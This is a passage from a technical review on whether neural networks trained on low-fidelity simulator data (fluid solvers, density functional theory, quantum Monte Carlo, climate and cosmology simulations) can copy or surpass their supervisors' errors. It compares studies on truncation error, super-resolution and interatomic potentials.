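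Koehler and Thuerey expect their result to depend on the equation, the solver, the network, the error measure and the length of the rollout, and they don't claim it as a general guarantee. They argue that it could still be useful in control systems that plan only a short way ahead and stay close to familiar states. But an engineer would first need some high-fidelity runs to find out where the network is more accurate than the solver. Koehler and Thuerey also cite a contrasting study in which networks learned the errors in their simulation data.

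All these experiments use one-dimensional equations on regular grids. Köhler acknowledges that the analysis relies on grids whose ends join up, which rules out most engineering problems. He expects the same mechanisms to appear in more complex simulations, but these experiments don't test that. They also measure the average error over the whole grid, and a network with a low average error could still be inaccurate on the quantity an engineer needs, such as the drag on a car.

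### How inaccurate the solver has to be

Koehler and Thuerey tested the third condition by making the Burgers solver more accurate. They solved its equations up to four times per step instead of once, and trained a UNet on each version. Each ratio compares a network with the solver it was trained on.

| Solves per step | Ratio at step 3 | Ratio at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
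| 3 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.84 |

A second solve removes almost all of the network's advantage, and with three or more solves the network never beats its solver. Koehler and Thuerey conclude that a network trained on a fairly accurate solver replicates it. But perfect replication would give a ratio of 1, not 1.84, so the network probably makes errors of its own that don't shrink as the solver improves.

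In Köhler's experiments, the networks' own error was usually around 1% of the size of the solution, and about 0.1% at best. A conventional solver can keep reducing its error far below that. If a low-fidelity solver is accurate to within 1%, a typical network of this kind has little chance of beating it.

A solver that stops early can also be part of the student instead of its supervisor. In another study from Köhler's dissertation, he and his colleagues trained networks together with a solver that reaches its answer by correcting it repeatedly. Training requires running this solver many thousands of times, so they began with very few corrections per run. They added more whenever the network stopped improving, until more made no difference.

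The final networks were as accurate as those trained with a fully corrected solver, but training needed up to 86% fewer corrections. For a two-dimensional flow problem, training took 62% less time. This shows that networks with errors of around 1% can't use a solver's last few digits of accuracy. It doesn't show that a student can outperform inaccurate labels, because the networks still learned from accurate target data.

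The same limit suggests that engineers may be wasting computation when they produce all of their training data with an accurate solver. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (Setinek, Paischer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Koehler and Thuerey, examines how to divide a fixed amount of computation between simulations of different fidelity. The best mixture matched the accuracy of training on high-fidelity data alone, while using up to 6.3 times less computation to produce the data. In this study, low-fidelity simulations supplemented accurate ones, whereas the networks in the superiority experiments learned only from the low-fidelity solver.

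## When a network learns the solver's mistakes

A network can also learn its solver's errors as if they were physics. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) report this for two equations in *What You See is Not What You Get*, the contrasting study that Koehler and Thuerey cite. Each of their networks replaces a single term of the equation, and ordinary numerical formulas compute the rest. Researchers use such hybrids, called NeuralPDEs, when they know only part of the physics. Many trust them more than pure networks because the known terms limit what the network can get wrong.

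### Truncation error

A program that stores a wave only at grid points has to estimate its slope from neighbouring values. The simplest estimate is the backward difference, which subtracts the value one point to the left and divides by the grid spacing $h$. Expanding the wave as a Taylor series gives

$$\frac{u(x)-u(x-h)}{h} = u_x - \frac{h}{2}\,u_{xx} + \frac{h^2}{6}\,u_{xxx} - \dots$$

The left side is what the program computes, and $u_x$ is the true slope. The remaining terms are the truncation error. For $u = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with $h = 0.1$, the program always gets 1.9 instead of 2. Halving the spacing roughly halves the error of this first-order formula and makes the error of a sixth-order formula, which uses three points on each side, about 64 times smaller.

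In the Burgers equation, the truncation error looks like viscosity. Putting the backward difference into the term $u\,u_x$ means that the program really solves

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \left(\nu + \frac{uh}{2}\right)u_{xx} + \dots$$

Mohan and colleagues set the viscosity $\nu$ to 0.03 and spread 100 grid points over a length of $2\pi$, so $h$ is about 0.063. Where the fluid moves at speed 2, the formula therefore adds an artificial viscosity of 0.063, about twice the real one. At speed 10 it adds 0.31, about ten times the real one. These estimates hold only where the wave is smooth. (The paper prints the advection term with the opposite sign, but a backward difference would make that version unstable, so this is probably a misprint.)

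Truncation error is easy to learn because it depends only on the current state and the step size. *Neural network-enhanced integrators for simulating ordinary differential equations* (2025) uses this to train networks that learn a scheme's error from accurate solutions and then correct the scheme. A network trained on the scheme's own output has no accurate solution for comparison, so it learns the error as part of the answer.

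### Matched and mismatched formulas

For the Burgers equation, Mohan and colleagues trained a network to supply the viscous term. All the training data came from one simulation of 50 steps, in which the fluid started at speed 2 in the left half of the domain and at rest in the right half. The solver used the backward difference for advection and a sixth-order formula for viscosity.

The network has three hidden layers of 20 units each, or about 5,000 adjustable numbers. During training, the hybrid runs for three steps at a time, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring the result closer to the simulation. Mohan and colleagues compared two hybrids that differ only in their advection formula. The last column, derived from the equation above, gives the term the network must supply to match the data.

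| Hybrid | Advection formula in the data | Advection formula in the hybrid | Term the network must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | First-order backward | First-order backward | $0.03\,u_{xx}$ |
| Mismatched | First-order backward | Sixth-order central | $(0.03 + 0.031\,u)\,u_{xx}$ |

The mismatched hybrid has trouble because its advection formula is the more accurate one. Its network has to make up the difference between that formula and the inaccurate data, so at speed 2 it needs to supply about three times the correct viscosity.

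The mismatched hybrid produced large unphysical oscillations even on the simulation it had trained on. Mohan and colleagues then raised the starting speed from 3 to 15 in steps of 1. The matched hybrid kept the overall shape of the wave but put the jump in the wrong place, and its error grew steadily with the speed. The mismatched hybrid's error grew much faster, and it oscillated across the whole domain at a starting speed of 10 and blew up at 13.

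The matched hybrid seems to generalize fairly well, but Mohan and colleagues argue that this success is mostly accidental. Its backward difference makes the same error as the solver's at every speed, so comparing the two cancels the error. At speed 10, both have an artificial viscosity about ten times the real one. The agreement between hybrid and solver is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned how real viscosity works.

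Mohan and colleagues also blame truncation error for the matched hybrid's misplaced jump. They trace the error to the solver's viscous term, where its size depends on the starting wave. This explanation is less convincing, because the network was trained only on speeds up to about 2, from a single simulation, and nothing in its structure makes it apply the same rule at higher speeds.

The second equation is a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for tsunamis near the equator:

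$$u_t = \left(\omega_0 - \tfrac{3}{2}u\right)u_x - \tfrac{1}{6}\,u_{xxx}$$

Here $\omega_0$ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The last term, called dispersion, makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, which produces ripples. This time the network supplied the first term, and a standard formula computed the dispersion. The data came from second-order formulas. The matched hybrid also used a second-order formula for dispersion, and the mismatched one used a sixth-order formula. Training compared only the final state, after 100 steps, with the simulation.

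Both hybrids reproduced the overall shape of the training wave, but the mismatched one added ripples. Mohan and colleagues then tested them on seven starting waves shorter or longer than the training wave. Both hybrids were less accurate on these, and the mismatched one had the larger error throughout.

Some of the ripples in both hybrids may come from the test waves themselves. The grid suggests that the two ends of the domain join up. If they do, six of the seven test waves have a sudden jump there, which the third derivative greatly magnifies. The training wave has no such jump because it fits exactly once into the domain. The jumps don't explain why the mismatched hybrid did worse.

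### What the eigenvalues revealed

Mohan and colleagues also measured how each hybrid responds to small disturbances. They calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each value in the next state changes when one value in the current state changes slightly. Each of its eigenvalues corresponds to one pattern of disturbance, which grows if the eigenvalue's size is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A disturbance that grows by 5% per step is about 11 times larger after 50 steps.

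On the Burgers training simulation, the matched hybrid's largest eigenvalue stayed close to 1, while the mismatched hybrid's rose above 1 during the run and increased sharply around step 20. At a starting speed of 10, both hybrids were unstable, and the mismatched hybrid's largest eigenvalue reached more than twice the matched one's.

For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, the eigenvalues cover all 100 steps together, so values far above 1 are normal. On the training wave, the largest eigenvalue was about 20 for the matched hybrid and 60 for the mismatched one. On a wave 1.8 times as long, the values were about 25 and 100. On a wave twice as long, the mismatched hybrid's value reached about 300, while the matched hybrid's rose much less. The matched hybrid's eigenvalues were also closer to the solver's.

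This check could be useful in a weak-to-strong test because researchers could reject an unstable student without looking at the hidden reference. However, a stable student isn't necessarily accurate. For example, the implicit advection solver in Koehler and Thuerey's study never amplifies a disturbance, but it flattens waves that should keep their height.

### Other reasons for the instability

Hybrids can become unstable even when their training data are accurate. *A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (Jendersie, Margenberg and colleagues, 2026) combines a coarse flow simulation with a network that corrects it on a finer grid. The network learned from fine-grid solutions, but the hybrid still developed unphysical patterns in the flow around an obstacle. By some measures, it did worse than the coarse simulation alone.

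Jendersie and colleagues traced the problem to a mismatch between training and use. The network was trained on states from a proper simulation, but in a rollout it received states that already contained its own errors. Retraining it on such states, with newly computed correct answers, made the hybrid much more stable. Mohan and colleagues trained their Burgers hybrids for three steps at a time and then ran them for 50, so those hybrids could have had the same problem.

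It could also have affected the mismatched hybrid more. The backward difference adds artificial viscosity, which smooths the whole solution, including the network's errors, while a central difference adds none. The matched Burgers hybrid may therefore have been stable more because of this smoothing than because its formula matched the data.

Swapping the formulas would separate these explanations. If the data came from the sixth-order formula and the hybrid used the backward difference, the two would be mismatched but the hybrid would still smooth out errors. Mohan and colleagues report that other combinations gave similar results but don't name them. The Korteweg–de Vries result supports their explanation, because both hybrids use central formulas for dispersion, neither of which smooths out errors.

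They say they checked that none of their combinations of formulas was unstable on its own. But they don't show how the mismatched hybrid performs with the correct viscous term in place of the network. They also don't compare the network's output with the two candidates, the real viscosity alone and the real plus the artificial viscosity. The evidence that the network absorbed the truncation error is therefore indirect, although the equations give a good reason to expect it.

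### Training on coarse grids and testing on fine ones

Neural operators, such as the FNO, accept grids of any spacing. Researchers can train one on a coarse grid and run it on a finer one without retraining, which they call zero-shot super-resolution. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) argues that what an FNO learns on a coarse grid can carry over to a finer one, because it learns how to change waves, which exist independently of any grid.

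Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, found that networks often fail on grids finer than the ones they were trained on. They trained Fourier neural operators on the Burgers equation, on two-dimensional turbulent flow and on Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. A network trained on Darcy flow with 16 points per side produced false stripes when they ran it with 128 points per side. In turbulent flow, false fine detail built up over the rollout, and the error differed by a factor of about 10 between test grids.

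A finer grid has more points and can represent shorter waves, so Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the two changes separately. In one experiment, they removed the short waves from all the data and changed only the number of points. The networks still added short waves that were in neither the training data nor the test data. In the other, they kept the grid fixed and changed which waves were present, and the networks failed again. Adding a penalty for violating the equation made the predictions worse.

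Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no method can always succeed. They construct a simple family of problems in which a single example is enough to learn the output perfectly at every training point. The members of the family agree at these points but differ in between, so the training data can't tell them apart. If the test grid has $m$ times as many points and the inputs always have size 1, then for some member of the family the mean-square error on the test grid is at least

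$$\frac14\left(1-\frac1m\right)$$

With four times as many points, that is about 0.19, however many examples the network has seen.

Success is possible if the outputs are smooth. Suppose that the output is a curve on a line and that neither the correct curve nor the network's is ever steeper than $c$. With $N$ evenly spaced training points, the mean-square errors satisfy

$$E_{\text{fine}} \le 2E_{\text{coarse}} + \frac{8c^2}{N^2}$$

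Doubling the number of training points cuts the second term to a quarter. For a shock, though, $c$ is so large that the bound is of little use.

Neither study tests whether a network copies a coarse solver's errors. Subedi and Tewari assume that the labels are correct at the training points. Sakarvadia and colleagues made their coarse data by keeping every second, fourth or eighth value, and so on, from a fine simulation, so their labels omit values but don't contain a coarse solver's errors. A solver run on the coarse grid would also get the remaining values wrong. If a network copied these errors, they would remain in $E_{\text{coarse}}$, and a finer test grid wouldn't remove them.

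Sakarvadia and colleagues solved their problem by training on several grids at once, using mostly coarse data with a small share of fine data. This is practical for engineers, but it gives the student some of the fine-grid answers that it must not see in a weak-to-strong test.

### Data from several solvers

Foundation models for differential equations train on data from many solvers. According to *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026), these models first learn from large collections of numerical solutions to many equations. Researchers then fine-tune them on labelled data for a particular problem.

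Mohan and colleagues worry that the solvers' different truncation errors could act like an adversarial attack, in which changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier fail. A network can learn different things from two solvers whose solutions look identical, because their truncation errors differ. *From Theory to Application* (2025) similarly warns that training data may be biased towards the solvers and grids that produced them. Neither work tests for these effects on a foundation model, so they remain conjectural.

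Mixing solvers could also help if their errors cancel. A forward difference, which uses the point to the right, has the same leading error as the backward difference but with the opposite sign. A network trained on equal amounts of both could learn the average, in which these errors cancel. But for a wave moving to the right, the forward difference makes the simulation unstable, so nobody would use it to produce data. The simple stable schemes all tend to smooth too much, so averaging them would leave much of that error. A network might also infer which solver produced a state, for example from how blurred it is, and reproduce that solver's errors instead of the average.

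Such a model is also difficult to test. Köhler points out that when one network covers many equations and solvers, it is unclear which simulator should be the reference or which one the network has to beat. A small experiment could avoid this problem by taking one equation with a known exact solution and two solvers for it, then training a separate network on each solver and a third on both.

### How copying and surpassing fit together

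Mohan and colleagues and Koehler and Thuerey seem to reach opposite conclusions, but their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Mohan and colleagues | Koehler and Thuerey |
|---|---|---|
| What the network computes | One term of the equation | The whole next state |
| Network design | Fully connected | Five designs, most of them suited to grids |
| Burgers training data | One simulation that starts with a jump | The smooth early part of many simulations |
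| Burgers test | Higher starting speeds | Later states, including shocks |
| Length of rollout | 50 or 100 steps | 20 or 50 steps |
| Reference | The solver that produced the data | A more accurate solver or an exact solution |

The difference in reference matters most, and its effect is certain, because no student can score better than a solver that is also the reference. A hybrid with less artificial viscosity than the solver would have scored worse for being closer to the real fluid. Mohan and colleagues' results therefore can't show that a student is unable to surpass its solver. The oscillations and blow-ups, however, would count as failures against any reference.

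Koehler and Thuerey's Burgers test has the opposite limitation. Both solvers have the same kind of artificial viscosity, so a network could copy all of its solver's artificial viscosity and still beat that solver.

Their advection test does measure truncation error. Most networks in this test were no more accurate than their solver after one step but became more accurate than it later in the rollout. A network that copies its solver's error in a single step can therefore still surpass the solver over many steps.

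The effect of the network's design is less clear. Koehler and Thuerey showed that it affects the result in their tests, but Mohan and colleagues tried only one design. In a fully connected network, every output can depend on every input, so the network has to learn the viscous term separately for each of the 100 grid points. A convolutional network applies the same local rule at every point, which might have made the hybrids more stable.

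A convolutional network would probably still have learned the artificial viscosity. Like the real viscous term, the false term $\frac{uh}{2}u_{xx}$ is a local rule that applies everywhere, so a preference for local rules can't separate the two. That preference might even help the network copy the false term more accurately, in which case the hybrid would match the solver better at higher speeds but be just as wrong about the real fluid.

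Label quality could also explain part of the difference. Koehler and Thuerey trained their Burgers networks on smooth waves, where their solver is most reliable. Mohan and colleagues' simulation starts with a jump, where truncation error is large. Both studies tested the networks on unfamiliar states, so new inputs alone don't determine whether a network surpasses its solver. But neither study varied label quality alone, so its effect is a conjecture.

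Rollout length clearly matters in Koehler and Thuerey's experiments, where some networks were more accurate than their solver for a few steps and then became less accurate than it. Rollout lengths can't be compared directly between the studies, because a step doesn't cover the same amount of physical change in each.

Researchers could settle several of these questions by repeating Mohan and colleagues' experiment with a much finer simulation as the reference. They could train both hybrids with a fully connected and a convolutional network, once on data that start with a jump and once on smooth waves. If the network has learned the artificial viscosity, the matched hybrid should agree well with the solver that produced its training data and poorly with the finer simulation.

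## Evidence from chemistry, climate and cosmology

Chemists often train networks on labels they know to be inaccurate, because accurate ones need too much computation. Most of these labels come from density functional theory (DFT), which computes the energy of a group of atoms from its electrons. The usual reference is CCSD(T), a version of coupled cluster theory, which is more accurate than DFT.

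### Two ways to compute an energy

Quantum mechanics describes electrons with a wavefunction, which depends on the position and spin of every electron. A water molecule has ten electrons, so its wavefunction has 40 variables. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (Akashi, Sogal and Burke, 2025) explains that density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. In principle, a functional (a rule that turns the whole density into one number) gives the exact energy. Nobody knows its exact form, so chemists choose among approximations. PBE, one of the most common, estimates the unknown part from the density at each point and how steeply it changes there.

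The resulting errors are systematic and can be large. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kcal/mol, but according to *Mitigating error cancellation in density functional approximations via machine learning correction* (2025), absolute energies from the popular B3LYP functional are off by 112 kcal/mol on average. Much of this error cancels when chemists subtract one energy from another, as they do to find the heat released by a reaction. A student could therefore copy a large error in absolute energies and still predict many reaction energies well.

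CCSD(T) works with the wavefunction. It starts from an approximation in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then adds corrections for electrons that change state singly, in pairs and, more approximately, in threes. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (Miret, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that chemists test new functionals against CCSD(T), and CCSD(T) against experiments. Doubling the number of electrons multiplies the computation by at least 8 for DFT and by 128 for CCSD(T).

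The student is a machine-learned interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The slope of this energy gives the force on each atom, which a simulation uses at every step to calculate how the atoms move. Many potentials calculate the energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, and each contribution depends only on the atom's neighbours within a few ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre).

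### Copying the density functional

Benali, Plé and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Accuracy Limit of Foundation Neural Network Models*, write that such models cannot be more accurate than their reference data. This seems roughly true for errors that come from the density functional used to generate the data.

*Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (Ikeda, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) reports that potentials typically differ from the method that labelled their data by less than 1 meV per atom (1 kcal/mol is about 43 meV). For 100 atoms, the total is at most 100 meV, even if every error has the same sign. But Miret and colleagues cite tests in which PBE, with a correction for weak attractions between molecules, was wrong by about 500 meV on how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. The comparison is rough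 because the figures come from different materials, but it suggests that the student ends up much closer to its supervisor than the supervisor is to the truth.

Diamond provides a more direct comparison. In *Machine-Learned Force Fields for Lattice Dynamics at Coupled-Cluster Level Accuracy*, Schönbauer, Carbone and colleagues (2025) trained a potential on PBE energies and forces for 200 arrangements of carbon atoms, then used it to compute the crystal's vibrational frequencies. The potential reproduced PBE's frequencies almost everywhere. Functionals like PBE underestimate the frequencies of diamond's fastest vibrations, so the potential also underestimated them.

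The potential differed from PBE mainly on a vibration pattern that didn't fit into the small crystal used for training. It gave lower frequencies than PBE for that pattern, so if PBE's are too low there as well, the potential is less accurate than PBE.

### Imprecise DFT as the supervisor

Students can be more accurate than their DFT labels when the labels' errors come from low numerical precision. In *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 highly varied arrangements of about 50 beryllium atoms each and labelled them all with PBE at six levels of precision. The levels differ in how finely the calculation represents the electrons' waves and how densely it samples the states the electrons can occupy.

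For each level, they trained a potential on half the arrangements and tested it on the other half. Level 6 can serve as the hidden reference, so the potential trained on its labels is the strong ceiling. The table gives root-mean-square force errors against level 6, in meV/Å. The superiority ratio and the PGR are calculated from these errors.

| Level of the labels | Seconds per calculation | Labels' error | Student's error | Superiority ratio | PGR |
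|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 418 | 243 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 10 | 163 | 117 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 15 | 78 | 109 | 1.40 | – |
| 4 | 19 | 51 | 107 | 2.09 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 10 | 107 | 10.5 | – |
| 6 (ceiling) | 996 | 0 | 107 | – | – |

The students trained on levels 1 and 2 are clearly more accurate than their labels. From level 3 on, the labels are more accurate than the ceiling, so PGR is not meaningful. The ceiling has an error of 107 because the potential is too simple to fit the forces exactly.

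These students beat their supervisor on the same kind of inputs they trained on, where Koehler and Thuerey expected a ratio of at least 1. The difference probably comes from the shape of the errors. The DFT program samples the electrons' states on a mesh, and the number of mesh points jumps as the simulated box changes shape, so the computed energy jumps too. The potential is smooth, so it can't reproduce these jumps. The errors also depend on the size of the box, which isn't directly available to a potential that uses only each atom's neighbours as input.

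Baghishov and colleagues' potentials are linear in their parameters, so Li and Cai's formula for linear students gives an estimate of how much of the labels' error the students copied. The copied error is the student's squared error minus the ceiling's. It is about 27% of the labels' squared force error at level 1 and 8% at level 2. These estimates are rough because the students fitted energies and forces together.

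The misfit would be a poor guide here. The level 2 student differs from the kind of labels it was trained on by 191 meV/Å, which is more than those labels' error of 163 meV/Å, so Charikar and colleagues' bound would require the student's squared error to be negative. The bound assumes that the student can represent the truth, which this student can't do.

The energies show more copying. The level 1 labels are too high by about 445 meV per atom on average, and the student's predictions are too high by about 446. At level 2, both are off by about 43. A constant is easy to learn, and the students copied it in full. With the average error removed, the level 1 labels still have an error of 222 and the student 105. At level 2, the figures are 47 and 26. The students therefore removed about half of the error that varied between arrangements and none of the constant part. (A constant has no effect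 on forces, because adding it to every energy doesn't change the slope.)

The result also depends on how much weight training gives to energies relative to forces. The figures above come from potentials trained with more weight on forces. When Baghishov and colleagues put more weight on energies, the level 1 student's force error rose from 243 to 900, which is more than twice the error in its labels. They explain that errors in the forces are spread evenly around zero and tend to average out, while errors in the energies distort what the potential learns.

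They compared the weightings using level 6, which a strict weak-to-strong test wouldn't allow. However, they could have chosen to favour forces without seeing any level 6 results, because DFT forces were already known to become accurate sooner than energies as precision increases.

Baghishov and colleagues also varied the size of the student from 105 to 4,186 parameters. The smallest potential did about equally well with labels from levels 3, 4 and 5, while the largest benefited more from precise labels. They conclude that simple potentials are less able to learn false features of the labels. But the smallest potential also had much larger errors of its own, which would hide any small errors it copied from the labels.

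This study includes a ceiling, several gap sizes and several student sizes, which are parts of the protocol that Koehler and Thuerey's network experiments leave out. It has no control with random errors and doesn't test the potentials on a different kind of input. It uses PBE throughout, so it doesn't test whether a student can overcome the functional's own error. That error is probably easier for a student to copy, because it usually changes smoothly as the atoms move.

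### Averaging out random errors

Quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) methods estimate energies and forces by randomly sampling electron positions. Repeated runs give slightly different answers, and four times as much computation halves the random error. Chemists can therefore compare students trained on DFT labels, whose errors are repeatable, with students trained on QMC labels, whose errors are partly random.

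Ceperley, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Training models using forces computed by stochastic electronic structure methods*, tested whether training averages out noise in the labels. They took an existing formula for the forces between silicon atoms as the truth, then trained one network on its exact energies and forces and another on the same labels with random noise added. They made the noise larger when they used more labels, to imitate a fixed amount of quantum Monte Carlo computation.

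| Training arrangements | Noise in the force labels | Student's error, noisy labels | Student's error, exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 113 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 1,540 | 173 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4,620 | 300 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

When trained on the most labels, the student has a force error of about 1% of the noise and a PGR of 0.99. It does less well on total energies, where training on labels with 60 meV of noise gives an error of 33 meV, compared with 13 meV for exact labels.

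The student trained on the noisiest labels performed best. If a total computing time $T$ is split evenly among $M$ labels, each label gets a time of $T/M$, and its noise has variance $CM/T$ for some constant $C$. Averaging over the $M$ labels divides this variance by $M$ and leaves $C/T$, so using more labels does not increase the noise in the average, and it shows the student more arrangements of atoms. Ceperley and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models.

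They also estimated how much of the noise in each label ends up in the student's error, which is close to the copying coefficient defined earlier. For forces, the estimate fell from 0.060 with 660 arrangements to 0.013 with 4,620. However, these estimates come from arrangements in the training set, which cover more varied conditions than the test in the table. On them, the best student still removed most of the noise, but its force error was 67, compared with 43 for the student with exact labels.

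Results with real QMC labels are more mixed. For water, *Machine Learning Diffusion Monte Carlo Forces* (2022) reports that longer QMC runs stopped improving the student well before their random errors became negligible. *High pressure hydrogen by machine learning and quantum Monte Carlo* (2021), by contrast, found QMC labels much harder to learn from than DFT labels. Its potentials learned the difference between two DFT functionals about four times faster than the difference between QMC and a functional.

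QMC also has a systematic error. The most common accurate version, diffusion Monte Carlo, fixes in advance where the wavefunction changes sign, using a simpler trial wavefunction that is often built from a DFT calculation. If these locations are wrong, the result is also wrong, and a student trained on QMC labels could learn this error.

For ethanol, the error seems small. *Accurate quantum Monte Carlo forces for machine-learned force fields* (Slootman, Poltavsky and colleagues, 2024) compared diffusion Monte Carlo forces with CCSD(T) on seven shapes of the molecule. Even with a simple trial wavefunction, the two methods agreed well on six of them. They agreed less well on the seventh, which was strongly distorted, but a better trial wavefunction reduced the difference.

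### Two functionals for dense hydrogen

Ceperley and colleagues also tested students trained on two functionals, PBE and vdW-DF, against QMC for hydrogen at pressures of 50 to 200 gigapascals. vdW-DF includes weak attractions between molecules and describes molecular hydrogen better than PBE does. They estimated each error after allowing for the noise in QMC. The forces are in meV/Å, and the energies are totals for 96 atoms, in meV.

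| Model | Force error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 418 | 3,360 |
| Student trained on PBE | 296 | 1,388 |
| vdW-DF | 153 | 1,240 |
| Student trained on vdW-DF | 320 | 1,412 |
| Different network trained on QMC | 83 | 1,109 |

The PBE student was more accurate than its supervisor, with a superiority ratio of 0.71 for forces and 0.41 for energies. This is an exception to the claim that a potential can't be more accurate than its labels, in a case where the labels' errors come from the functional. But the vdW-DF student's force error was twice its supervisor's, and the two students were about equally accurate even though the vdW-DF student had much better labels.

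A likely explanation is that both students were too simple to follow either functional closely. Their networks had only three layers of eight units. Adding a second network trained on QMC lowered the vdW-DF student's force error only from 320 to 287. PBE is so inaccurate in this test that a student with large errors of its own can beat it, but such a student can't beat vdW-DF.

The students also had some correct physics built in. An exact formula for the repulsion between the two atoms of an isolated hydrogen molecule supplied part of the energy they predicted, and the networks learned the rest. Ceperley and colleagues don't report how far each student was from its own DFT labels, so we can't tell how much of PBE's error each student copied. The comparison would be more informative with the same students without the exact formula, and with a model of the same size trained directly on QMC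 data as the ceiling.

The last row of the table shows that QMC labels can produce a much better student, although this student also had a more flexible design. The student didn't average out the noise in its labels as the silicon students did. The force labels had random errors of about 77, and the student's error was 83. The total energy labels had random errors of about 11, but the student's error was 1,109. Ceperley and colleagues conclude that their networks hadn't extracted all the information in the labels.

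### Adding accurate labels

When DFT isn't accurate enough, chemists usually give the student some accurate labels. One method is correction learning, also called Δ-learning, in which a model learns only the difference between two methods:

$$E_{\text{high}} \approx E_{\text{low}} + \Delta E$$

The low-fidelity method supplies most of the energy, and the network adds its estimate of the difference, $\Delta E$. This difference is usually simpler than the energy, so the network needs fewer high-accuracy labels.

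Schönbauer and colleagues used this method for diamond. They computed CCSD(T) energies for 200 arrangements, which took about 750,000 CPU hours. The correction raised the frequencies of the fastest vibrations above PBE's values and improved their agreement with experiment. They tested the same procedure on Hartree–Fock, a simpler method for which they could compute the vibrations directly. The procedure roughly reproduced the directly computed frequencies but was least reliable where Hartree–Fock differed most from DFT.

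Ikeda and colleagues wanted to study a sheet-like material whose repeating unit is too large for routine CCSD(T) calculations. They started from tight binding, a method even faster than DFT, and trained a correction to CCSD(T) on fragments of the material with up to 30 carbon atoms. The test included a molecule with 42 carbon atoms, and errors stayed below 0.4 meV per atom. This makes it more likely that the correction also works for the full sheet, for which they had no CCSD(T) result to compare with.

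The main alternative is to fine-tune a DFT-trained potential on fewer but more accurate labels. ANI-1ccx, an early example from 2019, learned from millions of DFT labels and then from about 500,000 at the CCSD(T) level. Benali and colleagues used 2.1 million DFT labels but QMC energies and forces for only about 20,000 arrangements, about 1% as many. *Upscaling DFT-trained machine-learning interatomic potential toward Quantum Monte Carlo accuracy* (2026) used roughly 1,000 QMC energies to adjust a potential for a single layer of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. The forces still came from the DFT-trained potential, so that potential remained part of the supervision.

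Accurate results can also be used before and after training. Della Pia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and efficient machine learning interatomic potentials for finite temperature modeling*, fine-tuned potentials for 23 molecular crystals, using about 200 DFT structures for each crystal. The labels all came from DFT, but they chose the functional by comparing several with QMC. To calculate the heat needed to turn each crystal into a gas, they used the potentials only for the vibrations. They took the energy that holds the crystal together, which makes up about 80% of that heat, from QMC. Their average error against experiment was about 3.3 kJ/mol, or 0.8 kcal/mol, but this accuracy can't be credited to what the student learned from DFT.

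Like other multi-fidelity methods, these methods don't test what a student learns from low-fidelity labels alone. Their success may even be a bad sign for a weak-to-strong test. If a few hundred labels are enough to learn the difference between DFT and CCSD(T), that difference is probably simple, and a student trained on plentiful DFT labels would learn DFT's error as if it were part of the energy.

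### Forecasting El Niño from biased climate models

Climate scientists also fine-tune networks because they have little accurate data, but their data are scarce because nobody can rerun the past. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, occurs only every few years, so even a century of records contains few examples. Climate models can simulate many more, but they misplace or distort some of the warming.

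Ham, Kim and Luo (2019), in *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts*, trained a convolutional network on simulations from a large collection of climate models to predict the temperature of the central Pacific from three months of maps of ocean temperature and heat. They then fine-tuned it on reconstructions of the real ocean from 1871 to 1973 and tested it on 1984 to 2017. The correlation between predicted and observed temperatures stayed above 0.5 for forecasts up to 17 months ahead.

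The network was trained on a century of real data before the test, so the result doesn't measure weak-to-strong generalization. A stricter test would train the network only on output from the climate models, then compare its forecasts with those models' forecasts from the same starting months.

Even then, the supervision would differ from a bad label on a correct input, because the climate model generates both the ocean maps and the later temperatures. The labels are correct for the simulated Pacific, and the error is in how that Pacific differs from the real one.

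### Galaxy simulations without an agreed truth

Cosmologists have several simulators that they trust about equally, and they can't tell which is right. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations of small regions of the universe, using different programs. These simulations can't directly resolve how stars and black holes heat and push the gas around them, so they rely on assumptions. Two of the main sets, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, make different assumptions about these processes but treat gravity in much the same way.

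Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, trained networks to estimate the density of matter in the universe from the properties of a single simulated galaxy. The networks were accurate to about 10% on the set of simulations they were trained on, but unreliable on the other set. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, instead used maps of all the mass in a region. Networks trained on maps from one set estimated the density of matter in the other to within about 4%.

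Networks trained on mass maps may transfer better because gravity shapes most of what the maps contain, while a galaxy's properties depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions about stars and black holes. The single-galaxy networks seem to have learned features specific to one simulation program, just as a student can learn the errors of the solver that produced its training data.

Neither set can serve as a hidden reference, because a network that fails on SIMBA might still be right about the real universe. The labels are also exact, since the researchers chose the density of matter for each simulation. As with El Niño, any error is in the simulated world the network learns from. These tests can show that a network depends on its simulator, but not whether it is more accurate than that simulator.

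### The simulator pairs compared

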